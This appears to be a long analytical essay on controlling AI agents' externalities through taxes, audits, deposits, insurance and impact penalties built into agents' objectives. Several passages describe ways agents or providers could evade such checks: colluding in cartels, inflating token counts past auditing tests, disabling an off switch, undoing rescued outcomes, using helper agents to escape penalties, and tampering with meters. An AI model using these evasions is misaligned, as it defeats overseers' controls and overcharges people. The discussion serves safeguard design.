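An inspector can measure the fertilizer in a river but often cannot tell which farm it came from. In 1988, Kathleen Segerson proposed a solution now called an ambient tax. The economist Karp describes it as a tax that each firm pays on total pollution rather than on its own share.

Suppose that *n* actors emit *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, that each unit does harm *h*, and that every actor pays for all of it. When actor *i* emits one more unit, its bill rises by

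∂[*h*(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)]/∂*e*ᵢ = *h*

Each actor therefore faces the full harm of its own extra unit, although nobody knows who emitted what.

The bills can be larger than what the records are worth to a company. For example, ten companies might have fleets like the one in the theory section, and no mirror. Collecting *x* units of records is worth 10*x* − *x*²/2 to each company, and each unit does harm of 1. Each company collects 9 units, as it would under an ordinary charge of 1. Total harm is 90, so each company is billed 90, although it caused only 9 of that harm. The records are worth only 49.5 to it, so it would do better to leave.

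A regulator can fix this by charging only for harm above a threshold and paying a bonus when harm is below it. With ten companies and a threshold of 90, nobody pays as long as each company collects 9 units. But if one company's carelessness adds 20 units of harm, each of the other nine must pay for all 20. *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* notes that many pollution managers expect such taxes to be hard to get accepted.

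Laboratory experiments with people playing the polluters have been encouraging. *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) tested two versions of the tax. When the players could not communicate, both versions brought emissions close to the social optimum. Changing the threshold did not affect average emissions, though it made the differences between individual decisions more costly. In the experiments for *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms*, firm sizes significantly affected group decisions, although theory suggests they should not.

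Collusion is a danger because polluters who cooperate consider their combined bill. In the example, one unit of harm adds 10 to the ten companies' combined bill, which is more than any unit of records is worth. If they agreed to stop collecting, the archive would owe each of them a bonus of 90, compared with the 49.5 each gained by acting alone. It would pay out 900 in total, and none of the companies would be using it. AI agents might well find such an agreement, since several of the models in Andon Labs' business simulations formed price cartels.

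Under an ambient tax, a company couldn't lower its bill by splitting its fleet among 100 accounts, because each account would be charged for the total. The company would instead want a single account, or none if it could send its requests under someone else's name.

### Presuming the worst

A regulator can also charge everyone a high default rate and lower it for anyone who proves they do less harm. The EU's carbon border charge works partly this way, and so does the Swedish NOx charge. A plant without approved monitoring pays as if it emitted 250 milligrams of NOx per megajoule of fuel, or 900 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. If it burns 50 gigawatt-hours a year, it owes SEK 2.25 million at the 2008 rate. Monitoring cost SEK 140,000 to 193,000 a year in the 1990s, so most operators would rather measure.

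The default charge has to be higher than the average harm. Suppose three fleets cause 1, 5 and 9 cents of harm per request. With a default of 5 cents, only the first has a reason to prove its actual harm, and the third pays 5 cents for 9 cents of harm. With a default of 10 cents, all three will prove their harm if proof costs less than a cent per request.

An agent would then try to control what counts as proof. A fleet could send light requests while the archive was measuring it and heavy ones afterwards, much as some European cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Continuous monitoring prevents this, as do checks at unpredictable times.

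*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) applies a related idea to token taxes. Norway taxes oil companies on an official "norm price" instead of the price they report, so a company cannot reduce its tax by selling oil cheaply to an affiliate. Under the paper's proposal, the cloud company that runs an AI model would check the developer's token count against its own logs. If that failed, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use for that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers.

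A standard based on the average can miss underreporting. If a typical answer takes 1,000 tokens, a developer whose model uses 5,000 can report 1,000 without attracting attention. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved, so governments would need the intrusive inspections for now. Companies that run open models on their own machines would escape all three stages. For them, the paper suggests researching an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

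### Falsified token counts

Token counts are easy to falsify because a model can split the same text in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens and a dishonest provider might report as four. The customer sees the same word either way. The paper proves that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport the split.

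A tax on characters would be easier to verify but less closely tied to the harm. Many models work through a long chain of reasoning that the customer never sees. A tax on the characters in the visible answer would miss most of that computing, and an agent could lower the tax bill by reasoning at length and answering briefly.

Auditors can catch some false token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares the reported number of tokens with the number the model would normally use for the same text. In experiments, the test detected dishonest providers within about 70 answers and wrongly flagged honest ones less than 5% of the time. The auditor needs the model's probability for each possible next token, which companies with private models may not want to reveal.

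In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then defeated three auditing methods, including this one. A provider could mix overstatements with understatements and inflate its counts by about 51% overall without failing the statistical test. Another method checks whether hidden reasoning looks relevant to the answer. A provider could pass it by submitting the same reasoning many times, which inflated the count by an average of 1,469%, enough to raise an honest $100 bill to about $1,569. Hoque and colleagues say these methods failed because the provider supplies or influences the evidence. They recommend evidence outside its control, such as secure hardware that certifies the count or a third party that runs the model again.

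Signed records can make some kinds of gaming harder. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a system that matches every charge to a signed receipt from the provider, and its auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks that the researchers tried. The system still relies on the provider to count honestly, because a signature can show only who issued a receipt and that nobody has altered it since.

This research is about providers that overcharge customers, whereas a tax gives providers a reason to report fewer tokens. Irwin and colleagues expect a dishonest company to do both, reporting a high count to customers and a low one to the government. Officials could catch that by comparing tax returns with customers' bills. If the company had to report the same count to both, a 10% tax would discourage overcharging only slightly, because the company would still keep 90 cents of every dollar it overcharged.

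### Paying first and claiming the money back

Charlottesville's bag fee gave households a reason to dump rubbish, because dumping was free and the city could not see it. Under a deposit-refund system, by contrast, the buyer of a bottle pays a deposit and gets it back by returning the bottle, so anyone who dumps the bottle loses the money even if nobody is watching. The economists Don Fullerton and Ann Wolverton have extended the idea to other kinds of waste and pollution.

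Suppose dumping an item does $1 of harm and disposing of it properly does 20 cents of harm. The government adds $1 to the purchase price and refunds 80 cents on proof of proper disposal. An owner who disposes of the item properly therefore pays a net charge of 20 cents, while one who dumps it pays the full $1. Each owner pays for the harm they cause, even though officials observe only the purchase and the proof of proper disposal.

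An optimizing agent would look for refunds on deposits it had not paid. It might bring in bottles from a place with no deposit, or claim for the same bottle twice. Refunds can also encourage people to create more of what the refunds were meant to remove. When Ethereum gave refunds for deleting stored data, users stored worthless data to delete it later.

Refundable deposits are harder to apply to digital goods because digital goods are easy to copy. If a government charged a deposit on personal data and refunded it on proof of deletion, a company could delete one copy and keep another. A deposit added to the price of AI chips and refunded when a recycler receives them would avoid this problem, since a chip cannot be in two places at once.

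### Auditing at random

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires heavily polluting plants to have auditors measure their emissions. The plants used to choose the auditors and pay them, at about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

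Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates (fine particles in the air) were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, the new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

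The trial tested the changes as a package, so the effect of the random checks alone is unknown. Plants also knew in advance when auditors would visit and could have run more cleanly on those days. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% when the engineers measured.

The results suggest a weakness in the proposed token-tax audits, because a cloud company that checks an AI developer's token count depends on that developer for business, as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants. A government could instead assign and pay the auditors. Faivre and Cen list independent public auditing as one advantage of using the tax system to regulate AI.

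An agent that minimized its bill would weigh the expected fine for a false report against the money it saved. If a false report saved it $100 and auditors checked one report in five, it would lie unless the fine was more than $500. It would also look for patterns in the timing of the checks and signs that a visitor was an auditor. To stop bundling as well, the auditors would have to measure the load on the server, not just check the count.

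### What each design needs

| Design | What someone must observe | What the actor must be able to pay | What the actor must not influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on measured harm | Each actor's harm | The cost of its own harm | The monitor, and the output that determines any refund |
| Ambient tax | Total harm | A bill for harm that others do | The total, and the list of who pays |
| High default rate | The harm of anyone who asks for a lower rate | The default rate | The time or sample used as proof |
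| Deposit and refund | The purchase and the safe disposal | The deposit, in advance | The evidence of disposal |
| Random audits | Harm in a sample of cases | A fine several times the gain from lying | The auditor's selection, pay and timing |

An owner's ability to pay matters more for software than for factories. A power station cannot disappear when its bill arrives, but the owner of a fleet of agents might be a company with no assets that closes after a month. Ambient taxes and large fines would have little effect on such an owner, but a deposit would still work because the archive could collect it before granting access.

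A charge can also combine these designs, as Sweden's does by using a high default to encourage monitoring. The archive could measure each account's use of server time, charge a high rate to visitors it cannot identify, and check a random sample of accounts. But it can measure use of only its own server, and the mirror is still free. Bundling used to cut the fleet's daily bill from $100 to $1, so moving to the mirror would have saved only $1 a day. If a better meter brings the bill back up to $100, moving would save the full $100.

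## Impact penalties inside an agent's objective

The company that trains the fleet can build an impact penalty into the agents' objective. This penalty can cover side effects that the archive cannot charge for, such as those on the mirror. Defining what counts as a side effect is hard. A designer can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but cannot list everything it might break on the way. Since the late 2010s, researchers have looked for general penalties that work without such a list.

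### Task reward minus impact

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposals in one form:

total reward = task reward − λ × *d*(current state, baseline state)

The deviation measure, *d*, is the distance between the actual world and the baseline. The agent loses λ points for each unit of that distance.

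Because λ is finite, the agent can still make a large change when the task requires one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that could break a vase to take a shortcut with one that must break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the penalty for either breakage is 5 points, and the reward is 1 point for the shortcut and 50 for the omelette. The robot walks around the vase but breaks the eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but the robot could not make the omelette.

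### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes on its own. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to its goal. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been a change from the starting state.

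The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

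Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Every version of the penalty that used this stepwise baseline passed Krakovna and colleagues' vase test.

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, because it can miss delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt changes little at first, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. Designers can deal with this by comparing forecasts of what would follow from the action and from doing nothing. That requires a good model of the world, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one.

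The forecasts also remove the reward for useful offsetting, where an agent undoes the effects of its own actions. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent loses points for the vase when it opens the door and gets none back for closing it. A designer could instead return to the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it doesn't put the rescued vase back. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the agent would then have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would end the rewards. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

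Doing nothing is not always safe either. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would lose no points for spilling coffee, because a spill is no deviation from a baseline in which the car crashes. "Follow the road" would be a better baseline, but a designer would need a different one for every kind of task.

### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

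Krakovna and colleagues' own deviation measure is relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

Here |*S*| is the number of states, and *R* is 1 if the agent can get from one state to the other and 0 if it cannot. (In another version, *R* is smaller for states that take longer to reach.)

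An invented example with four squares in a row shows how this works. A robot starts in square 1, with a crate in square 2, and can push the crate to the right but not pull it. The robot earns 10 points for finishing in square 2, which takes one push, and 11 for finishing in square 3, which takes two and leaves the crate stuck against the wall. The designer applies the penalty once, at the end.

A state is an arrangement of the robot and the crate. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all six arrangements in which it is to the left of the crate. After one push it can reach five of them, and after two pushes it can reach three. Relative reachability is therefore 1/6 after one push and 1/2 after two. With λ = 6, one push is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points and two pushes are worth 11 − 3 = 8, so the robot stops after one.

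A cruder measure would depend only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline state. The robot can't do that after either plan, so it would lose 6 points either way and push the crate to the wall for the extra point. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same difference in a larger gridworld, where agents with the cruder measure pushed a box into a corner, while those with relative reachability took a longer path that kept the box movable.

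### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took the action and then did its best at that goal. The designer scales the sum, for instance by dividing it by the number of goals, and then multiplies it by λ.

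Suppose the robot in the row has three auxiliary goals: getting the crate into square 2, square 3 and square 4. Each is worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it, however long that takes. The first push rules out square 2 and the second rules out square 3. With λ at 6 and three goals, the penalty is 2 points per push. One push is worth 8 and two are worth 7, so the robot again stops after one.

The auxiliary goals do not have to include what people want. Turner and colleagues expect designers to make mistakes and correct them later, which works only if the agent has not already destroyed something the corrected goal requires. Breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve many goals may therefore also preserve its ability to achieve the right one.

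The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five gridworlds. They generated 30 auxiliary goals at random for each trial and found that five goals were enough in the crate test.

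| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

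The comparison is better evidence about the baseline and the treatment of gains than about auxiliary goals. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their design choices. Their successful agent also planned with a perfect model, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

The results also depended on λ. Turner and colleagues' agents never reached the goal when λ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ for each test and kept the one that scored best on a measure that included safety. A designer in an unfamiliar setting would not have such a score.

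### SafeLife

SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns. Disturbing the green patterns nearby doesn't affect its reward, but the researchers measure that disturbance separately.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) penalized agents for each cell that differed from its starting state. On a building task, raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 1 reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and performance from 0.48 to 0.42. At λ = 2, the scores were 0.13 and 0.27. The penalty did worse on levels with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. In a removal task, setting λ to 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the board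 as it had been.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks with only one auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress images of the board into a single number, and the goal was to make that number high. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained the same way but without a penalty.

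| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

Turner and colleagues suspect that even such an arbitrary goal helped because destroying patterns makes most goals harder, so almost any goal can signal the damage. But they could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. They also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. On two of the tasks without spawners, a simple penalty for changing cells protected the green patterns better, though those agents earned less reward.

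### Acting through a helper

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent may be able to do harm through a helper. Suppose the robot in the row can build a second robot and program it to push the crate to the wall, but to cooperate if the first robot ever starts on an auxiliary goal. Building the helper then leaves the first robot's measured abilities unchanged. Afterwards, the first robot does nothing while the helper pushes the crate to the wall. The first robot's stepwise penalty is zero, because that penalty compares its action with doing nothing.

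Forecasts close this version of the loophole because they include what the helper will do while its builder does nothing. The builder could respond by programming the helper to do anything that doesn't affect the measured abilities. It could then use the helper to get work done in ways that it would have been penalized for using itself.

To count the helper's abilities as the builder's own, a designer would first have to define a helper. A boulder that the robot sets rolling can do the same damage but has no abilities to count. Counting the abilities of everyone nearby would be worse, because it would give the robot a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals.

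The gridworld agents could only move and push things, so they couldn't build a helper, but many language-model agents can start another agent with a single command.

### Goals that miss what people value

The auxiliary goals are a proxy too. If the robot's only auxiliary goal were to be able to return to square 1, neither push would be penalized, and it would push the crate to the wall. A fleet of agents whose auxiliary goals were to fetch various records could also do harm with little penalty. If it overloaded the mirror for an hour, readers would lose access for that hour, but the fleet would lose few points because it could still fetch every record later.

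Turner and colleagues suggest choosing more relevant goals. For example, a factory robot could first learn to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets, and then lose points for anything that made those jobs harder. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to give some states more weight than others. Both repairs require people to say more about what they value, and a general penalty was attractive largely because it avoided that work. Both also leave out whatever nobody thought to mention, as in the theorems on omitted attributes.

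Lindner and colleagues argue that deviation measures need a notion of value, since impact can be harmless or even good. They expect the lack of one to become a bigger problem as agents get better at prediction. In a chaotic world, even an ordinary movement eventually changes the weather. An agent that could foresee this would be penalized for almost any action, unless the measure distinguished a slightly different breeze from a hurricane.

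### Counting what others lose

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure the agent's own options, but an externality falls on someone else. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2021) adds to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others will be able to do after it acts. The weight on that estimate determines how selfish or selfless the agent is.

Suppose an agent gains 4 points by using a busy server now instead of later, while three readers lose 3 points each. If the agent weights others' losses half as much as its own, the readers' losses total 4.5 points and it waits. If it weights them one-fifth as much as its own, they total 1.8 points and it goes ahead.

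The designer still has to decide who the others are and estimate what they want. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes a shortcut in which the agent assumes that others value some of the same things it does, and presents this as a complement to impact penalties. The assumption would fail for a crawler and a human reader, since a ten-second wait for a page would bother only the reader.

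Side effects from several agents can also combine. Ten fleets might each slow a server by an amount too small to matter and together bring it down. But one agent may also be able to reverse another's side effects, as the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes. It also observes that earlier work had studied the effects of one agent at a time.

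### Penalties for language-model agents

An agent that writes text and runs commands has too many possible actions for anyone to calculate its prospects on every auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) therefore replaces the goals with overseers, such as smaller language models, that score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious baseline action.

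λ also changes after each action, by η × (*loss* − α), where η is a step size, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With η and α both at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a safe action lowers it by 0.01. Nine safe actions cancel one violation, so the long-run violation rate settles at about one in ten or less.

Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

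| Condition | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The method also kept violations close to the target in a test on software tasks. It depends on detecting each violation soon after it happens. In the games, other calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the detecting, so the measured rate would exclude any violation they missed. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against rare catastrophes.

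Other researchers penalize or block specific kinds of action. *RLVP* (2026) rewards agents for completing a task and penalizes them for breaking rules, such as changing something before reading it. In simulated system administration and customer service, the penalties brought violations close to zero and kept the success rate high. On a harder benchmark, they cut harmful actions about sixfold, though the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without them. A program can check such rules reliably, but an agent can read a file first and still make a harmful change to it.

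*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes systems that block tool calls that are hard to reverse. This resembles relative reachability, except that the systems ban such actions instead of penalizing them. A common standard for connecting agents to tools lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. These labels are advisory, so an agent that relies on them is relying on another proxy.

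*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) directly tests a penalty for harm to others. Language-model agents ask each other for favours, some of which can harm a team that is not present. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of requests that agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. If both figures describe the same requests, the share of requests that ended in harm fell from about 34% to 17%. Only about 3 of those 17 points came from granting fewer favours, and the rest came from granting safer ones. The success rate of the agents who asked for help still fell by 7 points. An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier changes seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours.

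## Whether an external price can replace a built-in penalty

For an agent that counts its costs, a bill and a penalty can have exactly the same effect. Let *V*(*a*) be the value of a course of action *a* to the fleet's owner, and let *m*(*a*) be the number of requests it sends to the archive. If the archive charges *t* per request, the agent looks for the action that maximizes

*V*(*a*) − *t* × *m*(*a*)

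If the company instead trains the agent to lose λ for each request, the agent maximizes

*V*(*a*) − λ × *m*(*a*)

When *t* equals λ, the two expressions are identical, so the agent makes the same choices. In the earlier model of the archive, the fleet would send 10 units of requests a day if they were free. Without a mirror, either a charge of 1 or a penalty of 1 would reduce that to 9. With a mirror, the agent would avoid both in the same way, so building a badly chosen measure into the agent doesn't make the measure harder to game. The main difference is that the charge costs the owner $90 a day, while the penalty costs the owner no money.

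This argument depends on four conditions. The charge and the penalty must use the same measure, and the agent must take account of both before it acts. The bill must also count in the agent's own objective, not just in its owner's accounts, and the owner must be able to pay it.

### Advantages of a price

The archive can change its price overnight. Changing a penalty usually means retraining the agents, which only their developer can do.

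A price also applies to fleets whose builders added no penalty. Without it, careful companies may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, safer agents will be at a disadvantage. A company that penalizes its own agents has a similar disadvantage, but a charge applies to its rivals too.

As with the charge on coal, a price can let valuable uses continue even if the archive's operators have no information about them. If each company chose its own penalty, a careful company might give up valuable requests while a careless one kept sending nearly worthless ones.

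A charge also raises money. Faivre and Cen suggest spending it on repairs, compensation or oversight, but note that it may go elsewhere unless the law reserves it for those uses. They add that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while other bills often need a supermajority.

### Bills that do not reach the agent

An agent rewarded only for collecting records has no reason to save its owner money. The archive invoices the company, and the agent may never see the bill. For the charge to have any effect, the company has to retrain the agent, tell it to keep costs down or give it a budget, each of which acts somewhat like a built-in penalty.

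The company may also pass on only part of the price to its agents. Suppose they count 20 cents of every dollar billed. Without a mirror, a charge of 1 then reduces their requests from 10 units to 9.8 instead of 9. The archive could get them down to 9 by charging 5, but a fleet that counted the whole bill would then fall to 5 units. A budget is even cruder, because an agent with $50 a day has no reason to save money until the $50 is gone, and then it stops however valuable the next request is.

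Sometimes the charge falls on the wrong company. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on firms that deploy AI products puts only indirect pressure on the firms that scrape data from websites. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including agents that other agents create, an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity, so the archive would at least know whom to bill.

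A price also applies only after someone has recorded an event, while a built-in penalty can apply to a prediction. Suppose a query has a one-in-ten chance of crashing the archive and doing $200 of harm. A penalty based on that forecast subtracts $20 from the query's value before the agent decides whether to run it. An agent that plans well would make the same deduction if it expected a $200 charge for a crash, but one that learns by trial and error might have to crash the archive several times before it learned to do so.

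Learning agents also often give less weight to later rewards. If an agent multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, a $100 charge that arrives 300 steps later counts as only about $4.90. Charging for forecast harm avoids this delay, but the forecast can be wrong. If it put the risk of a $200 crash at one in a thousand, it would subtract only 20 cents from the agent's reward.

### When the harm exceeds the payer's assets

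A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $50,000 runs a fleet of AI agents that has a 1% chance each year of destroying a database worth $1 million. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the company can lose only its $50,000, so its own expected loss is $500. If a $3,000 safeguard would remove the risk, the company saves money by leaving it out.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (2005) explains that people who could cause more harm than their assets would cover engage in the harmful activity too often and take too little care. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes a current example, young companies that sell legal advice from AI. Many have little money, and their terms of service often limit their liability. Their customers often turn to AI because they can't afford a lawyer, so they would struggle to sue.

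A built-in penalty isn't limited by what the owner can pay, since a developer can subtract a million points during training from an agent whose owner has $50,000. But an owner who won't spend $3,000 on a safeguard has little reason to pay for that training either.

Advocates of compulsory insurance propose an external solution to this problem. Companies with few assets will not buy enough insurance voluntarily. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives an example equivalent to a person with $30,000 buying $100,000 of cover, where 70% of the premium pays for liability they would never have had to bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a mandate corrects this by turning a possible future loss into regular premiums. It cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from environmental cases, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

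For the company with the risky fleet, full cover would cost about $10,000 a year without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so the company would buy the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company saves $3,000 by going without the safeguard. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes more generally that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe it and discourage care when they can't. A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of money, but that would shut out some small companies whose work does more good than harm.

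*Acting with AI* (2026) applies the same concern to AI agents. It argues that insurance settles who pays but encourages carelessness unless liability depends on whether the company verified its agent's limits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest premiums that vary with an agent's role and tasks. They also suggest that agents post a bond before high-stakes work and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. But a $50,000 bond deters no more than $50,000 of harm, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the insurers too.

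### Harms that a price leaves out

Money cannot undo some harms. Suppose an agent gains $6 by deleting the only copy of a record, and the archive charges $5 for the loss. The agent still comes out $1 ahead, so it deletes the record. Historians may later discover that the record was worth $5,000, but nobody can recover it. A built-in penalty for closing off future options might have prevented the deletion.

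Faivre and Cen worry that firms will treat payment as a moral licence to do irreversible damage. When such damage comes from producing something, they favour charging for the production directly, early in the supply chain. They contrast the unrestricted release of a powerful model that lacks safeguards with electricity use, where harm grows each time a system is used.

Other harms carry no price because nobody thought of them. Suppose the archive has a form for reporting mistakes, and the fleet submits 50,000 trivial corrections that volunteers have to sort through. The archive charges only for requests to read records, so submitting the forms is free. A general impact penalty might discourage this, but only if submitting them made it harder for the agent to achieve its auxiliary goals. Liability can cover harms that nobody listed, because a court can award damages afterwards, but the volunteers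 would still have to prove who harmed them and by how much.

Faivre and Cen's objection would hold for privacy loss and discrimination even if officials could measure the harm perfectly. A price suggests that some amount of violation is acceptable, and firms could weigh that price against their expected profits. The victim's loss may also so far exceed any feasible payment that a tax would trivialize it.

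A built-in penalty has the same defect as an external price if the agent's other gains can outweigh it. A hiring agent that loses 5 points for discriminating will still discriminate when it expects to gain 6. Faivre and Cen's objection therefore supports a ban more than it supports building the price into the agent.

### Influence over the meter

Under a charge, a lower meter reading saves the owner money, so the owner and its agents gain from influencing the meter. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing their transactions enough to avoid an automatic halt. They also worry that powerful people or a group of agents could take over the systems that run a market and disable its safeguards.

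Payers can influence the rules too. Faivre and Cen note that AI companies are well funded and technically sophisticated, while the people a tax is meant to help are scattered. The companies may win exemptions or a narrow tax base, and evidence links corporate lobbying to lower effective tax rates.

An agent with a built-in penalty may still gain points by tampering with the measure, but its owner gains no money from a false reading, so a company that wants the penalty to work has a good reason to fix a faulty meter. If the company doesn't want the penalty to work, it doesn't need to lobby anyone, because it chooses the measure itself.

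### A price read as permission

When parents at private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, collected their children after the 4 p.m. closing time, a teacher had to wait with the children. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted late parents at ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. Six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) at the start of week 5 for each child collected ten or more minutes late, and dropped it at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late parents per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

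| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't rule out either. The contract specified no penalty for lateness, so some parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They could infer from the fine that a small payment was the worst they could expect, and they would still have believed this after the centres dropped the fine. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy.

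The fine was also small. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

Later experiments found more mixed effects. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine proportional to the extra work, but fines made people who cared about others less likely to keep the agreement and more selfish people more likely to keep it. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the people who cared about others kept the agreement more often, perhaps because they could no longer think of the fine as compensating the partner.

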